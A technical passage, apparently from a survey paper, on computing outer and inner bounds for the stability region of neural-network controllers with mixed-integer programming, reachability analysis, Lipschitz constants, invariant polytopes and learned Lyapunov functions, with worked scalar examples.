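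The earlier version of the paper bounded this second set and stated a stronger theorem about it. The theorem says that if the direct test passes and the policy's inputs are admissible, the set is invariant and every trajectory from it converges without breaking a state limit. The policy −sat(2.2x) with a lower state limit of −0.2 is a counterexample. Its inputs are admissible, and it passes the direct test because each step reduces |x| and with it the baseline cost. The state 0.9 belongs to the set because the baseline is feasible at 0.9 and at the next state, 0.35. The state after that is −0.245, which is below the limit. The program never checked the step from 0.35 because the baseline is not feasible at −0.245. The later version drops the claim and certifies only a sublevel set.

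### Surviving for K steps

To find an outer bound on the constraint-admissible region, the engineer can leave out the baseline and follow the learned policy itself. Let S_K be the set of starting states from which the closed loop respects every limit for K steps:

xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Bπ(xₖ) and π(xₖ) ∈ U for k = 0, …, K − 1, with xₖ ∈ X for k = 0, …, K.

S_K contains the constraint-admissible region for every K, because a trajectory that never breaks a limit does not break one in the first K steps. The sets can only shrink as K grows. In the cart example, S₁ is the hexagon. As for Ω, solving one MILP per face gives a polyhedron that encloses S_K, but each MILP now contains K copies of the policy.

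In the scalar example, the distance from 2 grows by half at every step for states above 2. A positive starting state x therefore stays below 10 for K steps if (x − 2)(3/2)ᴷ ≤ 8, which gives

|x| ≤ 2 + 8(2/3)ᴷ.

The table compares this bound with Ω for the original policy.

| Steps (N or K) | Ω extends to | True region extends to | S_K extends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.333 | 2 | 7.333 |
| 5 | 1.868 | 2 | 3.053 |
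| 10 | 1.983 | 2 | 2.139 |

A state outside S_K will break a limit within K steps, so it is unsafe. For example, 2.2 is outside S₁₀, and its trajectory passes 10 at the tenth step. A state outside Ω̄ may still be safe, because being outside Ω̄ means only that one kind of proof doesn't cover it.

The program for S_K is harder to solve because it has 2K binary variables, while the scalar program for Ω has two regardless of the horizon. Bringing the survival bound within 0.01 of the true region takes 17 steps, and therefore 34 binary variables. The chained copies also reintroduce the growing big-M constants that Sosnin and Tsay studied.

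S_K can nevertheless be tighter than Ω when the imitation is imperfect. For the network that levels off at ±0.95, S_K extends to 1.9 + 8.1(2/3)ᴷ. For K ≥ 13, this is less than 1.949, the extent of Ω at horizon 10 with this baseline. Ω is looser here because it does not account for the effect of the weak inputs after the first step. Since any region certified by the completion test lies inside both sets, an engineer can bound that region more tightly by intersecting their polyhedra.

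The survival bound does not apply to the region of attraction without constraints. For example, the cart that starts at position 9.5 with velocity 1 is outside S₁, although it converges. The bound also depends on how strict the constraints are. If the scalar state could range up to 100, S₁₀ would extend to 3.70 instead of 2.14.

Increasing K indefinitely does not always give the constraint-admissible region, because a trajectory can satisfy the constraints forever without converging. In the scalar example, the fixed points 2 and −2 belong to every S_K. The set of states whose trajectories always satisfy the constraints is known in control theory as the maximal output admissible set.

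### Backward reachability

Research on reachability deals with closely related sets, made up of the states that lead into a given target set. Rober, Katz and colleagues (2022) distinguish two such sets in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*. The backreachable set contains the states from which some admissible input leads into the target, while the backprojection set contains those from which the network's own input does.

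All the sets above fit this scheme if every step also enforces the limits. The baseline's feasible set results from N backreachable steps from the terminal set. Ω results from N − 1 backreachable steps and then one backprojection step. S_K results from K backprojection steps from the set of allowed states.

Rober and colleagues compute outer boxes in two steps. They first ignore the network and minimise and maximise each state variable over the backreachable set, which gives a box. They then describe the network on this box only, add that description to the constraints, and solve for the extremes again. For linear plants they replace the network with a lower and an upper affine function, so linear programs are enough, but the resulting box is looser than with an exact encoding. To tighten it, they split the backreachable box into parts, bound the network separately on each part, and draw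 one box around the results. For nonlinear plants they encode a ReLU network exactly and enclose the dynamics between piecewise-linear bounds, which leads to MILPs.

For several steps, the solver can either go back one step at a time, using each box as the next target, or include all the steps in one program. The first method is faster, but Rober and colleagues warn that the error from the box shape compounds. On the cart, this method never shrinks the box. The allowed states form the box |p| ≤ 10, |v| ≤ 10, and one step back gives a hexagon whose enclosing box is the original one, so every further step gives the same result. Using the hexagon as the template doesn't help, because all six faces stay where they are. A single program with three steps lowers the largest allowed velocity from 10 to 7.67. At that speed, a cart that starts at position −10 and brakes fully is at exactly 10 after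 three steps.

Two papers add a refinement stage to the one-step method. *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) computes boxes one step at a time and then tightens them with a second series of linear programs. Akinwande and colleagues repeat the computation with each box as the new domain, because the constants and the bounds on the dynamics are tighter on a smaller domain. They stop after ten rounds, or earlier if a round reduces the volume by less than 1%. Over five time steps, the refinement made the outer boxes about 3.5 times smaller for a vehicle with four state variables and about 200 times smaller for an aircraft with six.

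Whether such a set is informative about stability depends on the target. If the target is an obstacle, an outer approximation contains every state that can hit it in the given number of steps, so no state outside the approximation can hit it in that many steps. If the target is a small neighbourhood where convergence is already proved, the exact backprojection set lies inside the region of attraction. An outer approximation of that set is then neither an inner nor an outer bound on the region, because it may include states that never reach the neighbourhood and omit states that need more steps to reach it. In the scalar example, the three-step backprojection set of |x| ≤ 5/6 is |x| ≤ 1.654. The outer approximation |x| ≤ 1.7 would contain this set but omit x = 1.9, which also converges.

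A proof of convergence therefore needs an exact description or an inner approximation of the backprojection set. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) computes inner approximations for linear plants. Its approximations include a state only if every input between the affine bounds on the network leads into the target. When the bounds are loose, the resulting set can be empty, though splitting the state space into smaller parts can help.

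Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, compute the exact set one affine piece at a time. If the closed loop is x⁺ = Fx + g on a piece and the target is Hx ≤ h, the states on that piece that enter the target satisfy HFx ≤ h − Hg. The union of these polyhedra can be non-convex, so it can leave out gaps that Ω̄ covers. An earlier paper, *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2020), covers several time steps by chaining copies of the network. If the computation stops early, the pieces found so far form an inner bound on the exact set, whereas an interrupted MILP gives an outer bound. The difficulty is the number of pieces, which Vincent and Schwager put at 10⁵ to 10⁶ for networks of only a few hundred neurons. Exact computation forwards in time has the same difficulty. Xiang, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise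 Linear Systems*, show that a ReLU layer turns a union of polytopes into another union of polytopes, and their method considers up to 2ⁿ pieces for each polytope that enters a layer of n neurons.

Akinwande and colleagues compute an outer box, then find an inner box by searching inside it for a large box whose over-approximated forward image stays in the target. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) outlines the same procedure. But in the FABRIC experiments, the outer boxes start from the states to avoid and the inner boxes from the goal, so the published volumes are not upper and lower bounds on the volume of the same set.

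For polynomial systems, *Controller design and region of attraction estimation for nonlinear dynamical systems* (2013) constructs both bounds without mixed-integer programming. It defines the region of attraction as all states that some admissible input sequence can steer to a target set. An outer bound on this region applies to every controller, including a learned one, as long as success means reaching that target with admissible inputs. The method then extracts a polynomial controller from the outer bound and computes an inner bound for that controller. The outer bound cannot show how much of the region a poor controller loses, because it does not depend on the controller.

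## The inner approximation

A sublevel set of the baseline cost J* is an inner bound on the stability region if it lies inside the completion set Ω and J* decreases throughout it. Ω itself is not an inner bound, because a trajectory can leave it. *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* fits a ball inside Ω and then an ellipsoidal sublevel set inside the ball. This takes little computation beyond the stability test, but the resulting set is small. In the scalar example, the construction certifies |x| ≤ 0.370, although the same theorem can certify |x| ≤ 1.333 and the policy converges whenever |x| < 2.

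### From a Lipschitz constant to an ellipsoid

Suppose the policy outputs zero at the equilibrium and has Lipschitz constant L. Then ‖π(x)‖ ≤ L‖x‖, so the input has norm at most Lr at any state within distance r of the equilibrium.

The engineer next needs the pairs (x, u) from which a feasible plan can start. They form a polyhedron Dx + Eu ≤ d, which Fourier–Motzkin elimination finds by removing the later inputs one at a time. Take the scalar system with terminal set |x| ≤ 1 and a horizon of two steps. The second input u₁ must satisfy

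−1 ≤ u₁ ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ 2.25x + 1.5u + u₁ ≤ 1.

A suitable u₁ exists exactly when every lower limit on it is at most every upper limit. Comparing them in pairs gives |2.25x + 1.5u| ≤ 2, which no longer contains u₁.

Row i of the polyhedron requires Dᵢx + Eᵢu ≤ dᵢ. If x can be any vector of length up to r and u any vector of length up to Lr, the left side can reach (‖Dᵢ‖ + L‖Eᵢ‖)r. Every such pair is therefore feasible up to the radius

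r* = min dᵢ/(‖Dᵢ‖ + L‖Eᵢ‖),

with the minimum taken over all rows. The ball of radius r* lies inside Ω, because the policy's own input is one of the inputs the formula allows for.

The last step uses the shape of J* near the equilibrium. With the LQR cost as terminal cost, J*(x) = xᵀPx on the terminal set, so small sublevel sets are ellipsoids. The ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ α fits inside the ball if α ≤ λ_min(P)r*², where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue. It fits inside a terminal set Hx ≤ h if α ≤ hᵢ²/(HᵢP⁻¹Hᵢᵀ) for every row. The largest level is therefore

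α = min{λ_min(P)r*², minᵢ hᵢ²/(HᵢP⁻¹Hᵢᵀ)}.

J* is convex, so no state outside the ellipsoid can have a cost of α or less. If the decrease test passes on this ellipsoid, trajectories that start inside it stay inside it and converge.

Only the Lipschitz constant requires an MILP. The projection is computed with linear inequalities, and the radius and the level follow from formulas. The decrease test is a separate, harder program.

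For the scalar policy with a horizon of one step, the constraint row that determines r* is 1.5x + u ≤ 1. With L = 1.2, r* = 1/(1.5 + 1.2) = 0.370. The terminal gain −1 in this baseline is not the LQR gain, so J* near zero is 2.64x² rather than the terminal cost of 2.67x². The level of J* is therefore 2.64 × 0.370² = 0.36. In one dimension, either function gives the same final interval, but with several states their level sets can be ellipsoids of different shapes, and those of J* are required for the proof.

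### Computing the Lipschitz constant

The policy has a fixed gain matrix on each affine piece, and its Lipschitz constant is the largest norm among these matrices. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, compute this maximum without listing the pieces. Their program, LipMIP, combines the usual encoding of the network with a second set of constraints for its derivative. The chain rule gives the derivative as a product of the weight matrices and a factor for each neuron, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if not. These factors are the binary variables already in the encoding, and four inequalities replace each product of a binary and a continuous variable.

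The scalar policy is u = 1 − y₁ + y₂, so its slope is −1.2β₁ + 1.2β₂. The three possible combinations of the binaries give slopes of 0, −1.2 and 0, so L = 1.2. Multiplying the norms of the two weight matrices takes almost no time but gives 2.4, which would shrink the ball to 0.256.

The program can overstate the constant at a state where a neuron's input is exactly zero, because the constraints then allow both values of the neuron's binary variable. For example, 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals x, but at x = 0 the constraints also allow slopes of 0 and 2. Jordan and Dimakis prove that almost no network has this problem. An overstated constant makes the ball smaller than necessary, but the ball is still valid.

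They compared several methods on networks with ten inputs and hidden layers of 20, 30 and 20 neurons, trained on synthetic data.

| Method | Result | Average time | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest slope at random points | lower bound | 0.30 s | −33% |
| Product of layer norms | upper bound | under 0.001 s | +997% |
| LipMIP with its binaries relaxed | upper bound | 0.03 s | +362% |
| Semidefinite program (LipSDP) | upper bound | 2.7 s | +39% |
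| LipMIP | exact | 38.8 s | 0 |

Any of the upper bounds on L gives a valid ball, including the bound LipMIP has reached if it runs out of time. An L that is too small makes r* too large, so the sampled value does not give a valid ball.

The formula for r* uses the 2-norm, while LipMIP handles the 1-norm and the ∞-norm. Li, Liu and You (2026), in *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs*, note that mixed-integer methods typically share this restriction and that converting their bounds to the 2-norm is conservative. One valid conversion is L₂ ≤ √(L₁L∞). For the double integrator in the earlier comparison, the LQR gain is −(0.579, 1.546). Its 2-norm is 1.65, while the conversion gives 1.81.

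*LipBaB* (Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan, 2021) avoids the conversion with a branch-and-bound method that is exact for every p-norm. The method starts with the whole input region and bounds each entry of the gain matrix by interval arithmetic, letting the slope of each undecided neuron be anything between 0 and 1. It then splits the region along the boundary of an undecided neuron and bounds the gain matrix again on each part. The gain is known exactly in any region with no undecided neurons. *ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) extends the method to all continuous piecewise-linear networks.

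Network size still limits these methods. The computation for one of Splittgerber's ReLU networks, with two hidden layers of 24 neurons, did not finish in 12 hours. For a network of the same size with GroupSort activations, it took about six minutes over the whole input space and gave a constant of 4.23. Restricting each input to ±0.1 cut the time to 5.1 seconds and the constant to 3.32.

Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, compute an upper bound on that constant by semidefinite programming and then test whether the bound is exact. These semidefinite programs become intractable for networks with hundreds of neurons unless a smaller equivalent network replaces the original near the state of interest.

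No method can be fast on every network. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that exact computation is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, and that the difficulty grows with the number of inputs. Deep networks can be hard even with few state variables. Li and colleagues prove that even approximating the constant to within a factor of 22/21 is NP-hard. Their proof repeatedly folds the interval from 0 to 1 with a tent-shaped function, so that n folds produce 2ⁿ pieces from a single input.

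They prove a similar result for the solutions of quadratic programs, which include MPC laws. But the problem can be solved in polynomial time if either the number of constraints or the number of decision variables is fixed. This helps with the small quadratic program inside the power converter's policy, whose slopes can be computed with the MILP for MPC laws in *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers*.

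### The direction of the input

An exact Lipschitz constant would still leave the scalar ball at 0.370, because the bound |u| ≤ 1.2|x| limits the size of the input but not its sign. The formula therefore allows for an input of +1.2x, which would move the state to 2.7x, while the real policy moves it to 0.3x.

As a result, stronger feedback gives a smaller ball. The policy −sat(2x) has the same completion set as −sat(1.2x), but its ball has a radius of only 0.286. A policy that applies no input would have a ball of radius 0.667, although it fails the decrease test and every nonzero state diverges under it. Lengthening the horizon to 10 increases the radius for −sat(1.2x) to 0.731, but no horizon can increase it beyond 2/2.7 = 0.741, while Ω approaches 2.

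The remedy is to separate a linear part from the policy. Write π(x) = Kx + e(x), where K is a stabilising gain and e has Lipschitz constant Λ. Row i then becomes (Dᵢ + EᵢK)x + Eᵢe(x) ≤ dᵢ, and the radius is

r = min dᵢ/(‖Dᵢ + EᵢK‖ + Λ‖Eᵢ‖).

The matrix Dᵢ + EᵢK includes the effect of the feedback, so only the remainder e has an unknown direction. Fabiani and Goulart already compute a constant of this kind, the largest difference between the network's gain and the LQR gain over a chosen set.

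The choice of set matters because Λ can be much smaller locally. With K = −1.2, the remainder in the scalar example is zero for |x| ≤ 5/6. The bounds on the next state would allow a radius of 3.33, but the input limit and the edge of the chosen interval each limit it to 0.833. Using a local constant without separating the linear part would not help here, since the slope is already −1.2 at zero, but it helps when the steepest pieces of the network lie far from the equilibrium.

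An MILP can also find the exact radius. For each row, it finds the state closest to the equilibrium among those that satisfy Dᵢx + Eᵢπ(x) ≥ dᵢ. The smallest of these distances is the radius of the largest ball that fits inside Ω, which is 4/3 in the scalar example. With several states, the program stays linear only if the distance is measured in the 1-norm or the ∞-norm. Minimising the 2-norm makes it a convex MIQP.

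### Round balls and unequal units

A ball extends equally far in every direction, so its size depends on the units of the state. In the converter example, the current ranges from 0 to 0.2 and the voltage from 0 to 7, with the equilibrium at a current of 0.05 and a voltage of 5. In these units the radius cannot exceed 0.05, because a larger ball would include negative currents. Within the ball, the voltage can therefore differ from 5 by at most 0.05, although its limits allow a rise of 2 or a drop of 5.

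The ball's radius can be at most 0.05, so the ball covers at most 0.6% of the allowed rectangle. An ellipse with half-axes of 0.05 and 2 would cover 22%. Schwan and colleagues call their inner approximation for the converter "very conservative" and attribute this to the Lipschitz bound. The ball's shape is a second cause, since even a Lipschitz constant of zero would not allow a radius above 0.05.

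Rescaling the state removes this limit. The best choice of coordinates is y = P^{1/2}x, because ‖y‖² = xᵀPx and a ball in y is then a sublevel set of J* wherever J* is quadratic. This also avoids the loss from fitting an ellipsoid into a ball. The radius in the new coordinates is

r = min dᵢ/(√(DᵢP⁻¹Dᵢᵀ) + L_P‖Eᵢ‖),

where L_P is the largest norm of the gain matrix multiplied by P^{−1/2}, and the certified level is r².

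For the double integrator, rescaling the coordinates allows a much higher level. Solving the LQR problem gives a matrix P with smallest eigenvalue 1.045. Any policy that matches the LQR gain near the equilibrium has L ≥ 1.65, so in the original coordinates the input limit |u| ≤ 1 alone keeps the radius below 0.61 and the level below 0.39. In the rescaled coordinates, the same input limit and gain allow a level of 1.11.

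### The terminal set and the projection

The level of 1.11 is also the largest at which the ellipse fits inside the double integrator's terminal set, although the state limits alone would allow a level of 180. The ellipse has an area of about 1.6, compared with 400 for the square of allowed states.

The convergence proof doesn't require the ellipsoid to lie inside the terminal set. That restriction only ensures that J* has a simple formula. Outside the terminal set, J* is piecewise quadratic and its sublevel sets are not ellipsoids, but they are still convex, and trajectories cannot leave them while J* decreases. In the scalar example, the exact ball reaches 4/3, and the restriction would reduce it to 1. Without the restriction, there is no closed form for the level, and an engineer has to solve the MPC problem to check whether a given state is in the set.

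Projection becomes the obstacle on larger systems. Eliminating a variable with ten upper and ten lower limits can turn 20 inequalities into 100. If the inequalities keep splitting evenly between upper and lower limits, the next elimination can produce 2,500 and the one after that more than 1.5 million. Many are redundant, but finding and deleting them also takes time. A plan with horizon N and m inputs requires (N − 1)m eliminations.

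Using the ∞-norm avoids the projection. Balls in this norm are boxes, and the feasible pairs form a convex set, so a box of pairs is feasible if all its corners are. One linear program with a separate plan for each corner therefore finds the largest radius. A box has 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ corners, or 8 for the converter and 256 for a system with six states and two inputs.

### Searching for the largest sublevel set

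The ball serves only to find a sublevel set on which the decrease test applies. The engineer can instead pick a level γ and use a mixed-integer solver to run the test directly over all states with J*(x) ≤ γ. This adds one constraint to the MIQP, J(x̃, ũ) ≤ γ, because a state belongs to the sublevel set exactly when some feasible plan from it has J at most γ. The constraint is convex quadratic, so it adds no nonconvexity to the already indefinite program.

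If the test passes at one level, it passes at every lower level, so the engineer can find the largest level by bisection. Ten tests narrow the range by a factor of about 1,000. At each level, the engineer must also check separately that every state in the set has a completion. If projection takes too much computation, another program can search for the state at which even the best plan violates its constraints most. Replacing the inner minimisation with its optimality conditions turns this search into a mixed-integer program too.

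In the scalar example, this search recovers all of |x| ≤ 4/3. For the network that levels off at ±0.95, it stops at level 5.10, which is exactly the edge of that network's completion set.

The search is simpler if the test has already passed on a polytope. Because J* is convex, a convex quadratic program without binary variables gives its minimum on each face of the polytope. The smallest of these minima is the largest level whose sublevel set fits inside the polytope. The same programs would give the exact value of the constant c that Fabiani and Goulart estimated numerically.

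Published searches of this kind mostly use other Lyapunov functions. In *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021), the function is a neural network and need not be convex, so the search for its largest sublevel set inside a verified box is an MILP with one binary variable per face. According to the paper, the resulting set can be small because the function stays fixed during the search. For a two-wheeled inverted pendulum, *Synthesis and SOS-based Stability Verification of a Neural-Network-Based Controller* (2025) replaces the binary variables with polynomial conditions. It describes each neuron by y ≥ a, y ≥ 0 and y(y − a) = 0, then looks for the largest level by sum-of-squares programming, a form of semidefinite programming.

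The warning about a fixed function also applies to J*. A sublevel set must stop at the first state where the test fails, even if J* decreases everywhere else at that level. One way to get past such a state is to use the certified set as a target and add all states from which the policy reaches it within k steps without breaking a constraint. In the scalar example, even the original interval grows from 0.370 to 0.914 after one step, 1.276 after two and 1.517 after three. A larger target needs fewer steps, and so fewer copies of the policy.

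## Inner regions found without a baseline controller

An engineer can use the sublevel sets of J* only with a stabilising MPC law to compare with the network. A network trained by reinforcement learning, or supplied by another company, may come without one. A verifier can then work on the closed loop directly, but must prove that trajectories stay in the region and converge without relying on an MPC law.

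### Invariant sets from one-step images

A verifier can use MILPs to check whether a polytope F of starting states is positively invariant. As with the outer approximation, it solves one program per face, this time maximising Cᵢx⁺ over all x in F. If no maximum exceeds the bound that defines its face, F is positively invariant. If F also lies within the state limits and the policy keeps inputs within their limits, no trajectory starting in F violates a constraint.

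Karg and Lucia used this check in the example with the corrected ten-neuron network. The plant is an undamped oscillator, although they call it a double integrator, because its matrix rotates the state by one radian per step. Each state variable must stay within ±5 and the input within ±1. They computed their starting set, a ten-sided polygon, from an MPC problem with a three-step horizon. The polygon's published inequalities give an area of about 34.6, roughly a third of the allowed square.

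The one-step programs showed that the polygon is invariant. Programs with six chained copies of the network then showed that every trajectory starting in the polygon is inside a smaller one, of area 3.4, after six steps. In the smaller polygon, the network equals the LQR law and the state converges to zero, so every trajectory from the starting polygon converges to zero. Two extra neurons clip the network's output, so each step has twelve neurons and the six-step program has up to 72 binary variables.

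Although the proof does not use the MPC law, Karg and Lucia needed the MPC problem to find the starting set. Teichrib computes such a set from the closed loop alone. Let R̄(F) be the smallest polytope with given face directions that contains the one-step image of F. The algorithm starts from the set X of allowed states and repeats

F₀ = X, Fₖ₊₁ = R̄(Fₖ) ∩ X

until R̄(Fₖ) lies inside Fₖ. The last set is invariant and becomes F. Each application of R̄ needs one MILP per face.

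To find where the trajectories end up, the verifier applies R̄ to F repeatedly. Since R̄(F) lies inside F, each resulting set is invariant and lies inside the one before. A trajectory that starts in F is in the k-th set after k steps. The verifier stops at a suitably small set T, and every trajectory that starts in F enters T and stays there.

Each program contains only one copy of the policy, however many steps the sequence takes. The enclosure errors accumulate, as in backward reachability. But Teichrib points out that repeated enclosure has another advantage, because a tight polytope around the exact k-step image may not be invariant even when F is invariant.

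### Why the starting set matters

In the scalar example, suppose the algorithm starts from |x| ≤ 1.9. The largest next state is 1.5 × 1.9 − 1 = 1.85, so the interval is invariant. Further steps reduce the bound to 1.775, 1.66, 1.49, 1.24, 0.86 and 0.29. The last interval lies inside |x| ≤ 5/6, where the loop is x⁺ = 0.3x, so every trajectory that starts in |x| ≤ 1.9 converges to zero. This certified interval covers 95% of the true region of attraction.

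Suppose the algorithm starts from the actual state limits, |x| ≤ 10. The image is |x| ≤ 14, and intersecting it with the limits gives |x| ≤ 10 again. The iteration therefore stalls, although invariant intervals such as |x| ≤ 1.9 exist.

The algorithm stalls because it discards the states that no trajectory enters, which need not be the states from which trajectories leave. The loop diverges from x = 9, but 9 is the successor of 6.67, from which the loop also diverges, and both remain in the set. Teichrib proves that the algorithm terminates if, after some number of steps, the enclosed images of X fit inside X and have stopped growing. In the scalar example, the images of |x| ≤ 10 have bounds of 14, 20 and 29, so the condition fails. The algorithm suits loops in which the policy brings every allowed state back within a few steps, but it can fail on an unstable plant with weak inputs and wide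 state limits.

Discarding the states that leave does not produce an invariant set either, because it gives the survival sets S_K from the outer approximation, which shrink toward |x| ≤ 2 but never become invariant. The engineer can instead scale one of these sets down and test the result. S₁₀ extends to |x| = 2.139, and scaling it by 0.9 gives |x| ≤ 1.925, which passes the invariance test. With several state variables, the engineer can scale the polyhedron around S_K in the same way, but there is no guarantee that any scaled copy will pass.

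### Measured invariant sets

Teichrib tested the algorithm on a plant that switches between four linear models, with both state variables limited to ±10 and the input to ±1. The policy was a maxout network with three layers of three neurons, trained on an MPC law sampled at 1,000 random states, excluding the infeasible ones. The algorithm stopped after one iteration. The set F runs from −7.15 to 8.76 in the first variable and from −10 to 8.37 in the second, and covers 73% of the allowed square. The final set T has an area of only 0.34.

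In a second example, an unknown disturbance of up to 0.15 acts on each state variable at every step. The support-function program includes the disturbance as another variable, so it finds the worst combination of state and disturbance. F runs from −7.3 to 8.91 in the first state variable and from −10 to 8.52 in the second, covering about 75% of the square. Teichrib also simulated 100 trajectories from the upper left corner of F with random disturbances, and all of them stayed in F and entered T.

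F is larger with a disturbance, even though the disturbance makes the plant harder to control. Three of its four bounds lie exactly 0.15 further out than in the undisturbed example, and the fourth is the state limit. F grows because the algorithm builds it from the image of the allowed square, which a disturbance spreads out. A set that is invariant under every disturbance is also invariant without any. So if the two examples share a plant and a network, as the matching bounds suggest, the larger set is also invariant in the undisturbed example, and the algorithm did not find the largest invariant set there.

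A persistent disturbance also prevents T from shrinking to a point. Under Teichrib's stopping rule with tolerance ε, the verifier divides the current set by 1 + ε and checks whether the enclosed image of this smaller set contains the smaller set. If so, the current set is at most 1 + ε times as large as the limit of the sequence. In the scalar example with a disturbance of up to 0.15, a small interval |x| ≤ a becomes |x| ≤ 0.3a + 0.15, and the limit is |x| ≤ 0.214. Starting from |x| ≤ 1.6 with ε = 0.1, the rule stops after nine steps at |x| ≤ 0.224.

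Without a disturbance, the scalar sets shrink to the point zero and the rule never applies. The engineer can stop as soon as the linear analysis applies, as in the seven-step proof above. When no such analysis is available, Teichrib switches near the equilibrium to a different controller that has a quadratic Lyapunov function. The designer chooses an ellipsoidal sublevel set of this function large enough to contain T. All trajectories from F then converge to zero, but the proof applies to the combined controller, not to the network alone.

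### Choosing the face directions

The face directions affect an invariance test more than an outer bound, because a loose enclosure can make a shrinking set appear to grow. For example, if a loop rotates the state by one radian and shrinks it by 10% at every step, every disc around the equilibrium is invariant. But the smallest upright box around a square rotated by one radian is 1.38 times as wide as the square. Even after the 10% shrinkage, a verifier that uses boxes would compute a box 24% wider at each step (0.9 × 1.38 = 1.24) and could not certify anything.

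A regular octagon solves the problem. Rotation widens its enclosure by at most 8%, but contraction by a factor of 0.9 brings the width to at most 0.9 × 1.08 ≈ 0.97 times the original. The proof therefore succeeds with the octagon's eight programs, but never with the four programs for a box.

For affine plants with ReLU policies, *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (2022) instead changes the template during the computation. In the rotating loop, turning the box by one radian at every step would make each enclosure exact. The verifier must still compare a later polytope with the first one to prove that trajectories return. In this loop, the turned box fits inside the original after three steps.

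### Learning a Lyapunov function from counterexamples

The engineer has to guess the shape of an invariant polytope, whereas a learned Lyapunov function determines the shape through its sublevel sets. The usual procedure alternates between a learner and a verifier. The learner proposes a function V that decreases at a finite list of sample states. The verifier solves a mixed-integer program to find a state at which V does not decrease. If it finds one, it adds the state to the list and the learner proposes a new V. If it proves that none exists, V is valid on the whole set under study.

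*Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) uses a convex program as the learner. For example, under the earlier policy u = −2x − max(0, x), the loop near zero multiplies positive states by −1.5 and negative states by −0.5. Suppose the learner looks for a function equal to px² for positive x and x² for negative x, with p between 0 and 10.

The learner starts in the middle of the range, at p = 5. The verifier returns x = −0.2, which moves to 0.1 and raises V from 0.04 to 0.05. A valid function must satisfy 0.25p < 1 there, which rules out every p of 4 or more. The learner next tries p = 2. The verifier returns x = 0.2, which moves to −0.3 and raises V from 0.08 to 0.09. This rules out every p of 2.25 or less. The third proposal, p = 3.125, has no counterexample.

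When V has more parameters, each counterexample still gives a linear inequality on them, because V is a weighted sum of fixed terms. The remaining candidates form a convex set, and the learner proposes a point near its centre, so any new counterexample removes a large part of the set. The method finds a valid function after finitely many rounds if the valid parameters fill a region of nonzero volume. If the chosen form contains no valid function, the closed loop may still be stable, and the engineer has to try a richer form.

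Neural networks are a much richer form of Lyapunov function, but training one is no longer a convex problem, and the procedure is no longer guaranteed to terminate in finitely many steps. In 2020, Dai, Landry and colleagues used an MILP to verify neural Lyapunov functions for piecewise-linear systems. A year later, *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* trained the controller and the Lyapunov function together. Wu, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems*, added a fast gradient search for counterexamples, so that the slower verifier runs only when the search finds none.

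The verifier's program contains one copy of the policy and two copies of V, one for the current state x and one for the next state x⁺. It maximises V(x⁺) − V(x). In the scalar example with V(x) = |x|, the maximum over 0.1 ≤ |x| ≤ 1.9 is −0.05, at x = 1.9, so V decreases after one step from any state in that range. If the range included zero, the maximum would be zero, and numerical error could hide a small violation. Verifiers therefore usually exclude a neighbourhood of the equilibrium.

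### Enlarging the region ring by ring

*Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) extends the method of Wu and colleagues by using Lyapunov functions that are positive by construction, so the verifier only has to check that they decrease along trajectories. It also enlarges the verified region after training.

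One of their functions adds a small multiple of the 1-norm to a ReLU network that cannot go below zero. Another uses an input-convex network, whose weights between layers are nonnegative, so that V is convex. The most elaborate is the Polyak-Łojasiewicz network, or PLNet,

V(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖²,

where G is a network that changes the distance between any two states by a factor of at least μ and at most ν. V therefore lies between μ²‖x‖²/2 and ν²‖x‖²/2. Functions with squared terms turn the verification problem from an MILP into an MIQP, which is generally nonconvex.

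Training starts with a controller that imitates an LQR law, then fits the Lyapunov function to this controller, and finally adjusts both together until the verifier accepts them on a box around the equilibrium. The verifier splits the box into cells and solves a program for each. Since the plants are nonlinear, it encloses their dynamics between affine bounds.

A decrease in V alone does not keep trajectories inside the box, so Ledesma Martin and Pauli take a larger box that contains every state reachable from the first box in one step. Let c* be the smallest value of V in the gap between the two boxes. A trajectory that starts in the inner box with V < c* cannot land in the gap, because V would have to rise, and it cannot jump past the gap in one step. It therefore stays in the inner box. They also claim in their proposition that the full sublevel set lies inside the inner box. This may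 be false for a plain ReLU network, since V can fall below c* again beyond the larger box, but their algorithm keeps only the part of the set inside the inner box.

The verifier enlarges the region by checking the decrease on the ring between the current box and a slightly larger one. It continues outward one ring at a time until a check fails, without retraining either network. The value c* is then recomputed for the largest verified box.

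"Outer and Inner Bounds on the Stability Region of a Learned Controller by Mixed-Integer Linear Programming" reports tests of six types of function on two systems, with five training runs each and a limit of 15 minutes per run. For an inverted pendulum, the training box was ±12 in both variables and the expansion could go up to ±30. For a vehicle following a circular path, the corresponding limits were ±3 and ±9. The table gives the average certified areas.

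| Lyapunov function | Pendulum, training box | Pendulum, enlarged | Vehicle, training box | Vehicle, enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ReLU network | 40.1 | 193.9 | 9.8 | 16.0 |
| ReLU network plus 1-norm | 24.5 | 112.5 | 7.4 | 8.6 |
| Convex network plus 1-norm | 50.4 | 256.0 | 8.7 | 13.0 |
| Convex network plus squared 2-norm | 33.6 | 211.5 | 9.3 | 16.2 |
| PLNet | 132.3 | 820.7 | 13.6 | 24.2 |
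| Quadratic function | 60.5 | 323.8 | 12.1 | 55.8 |

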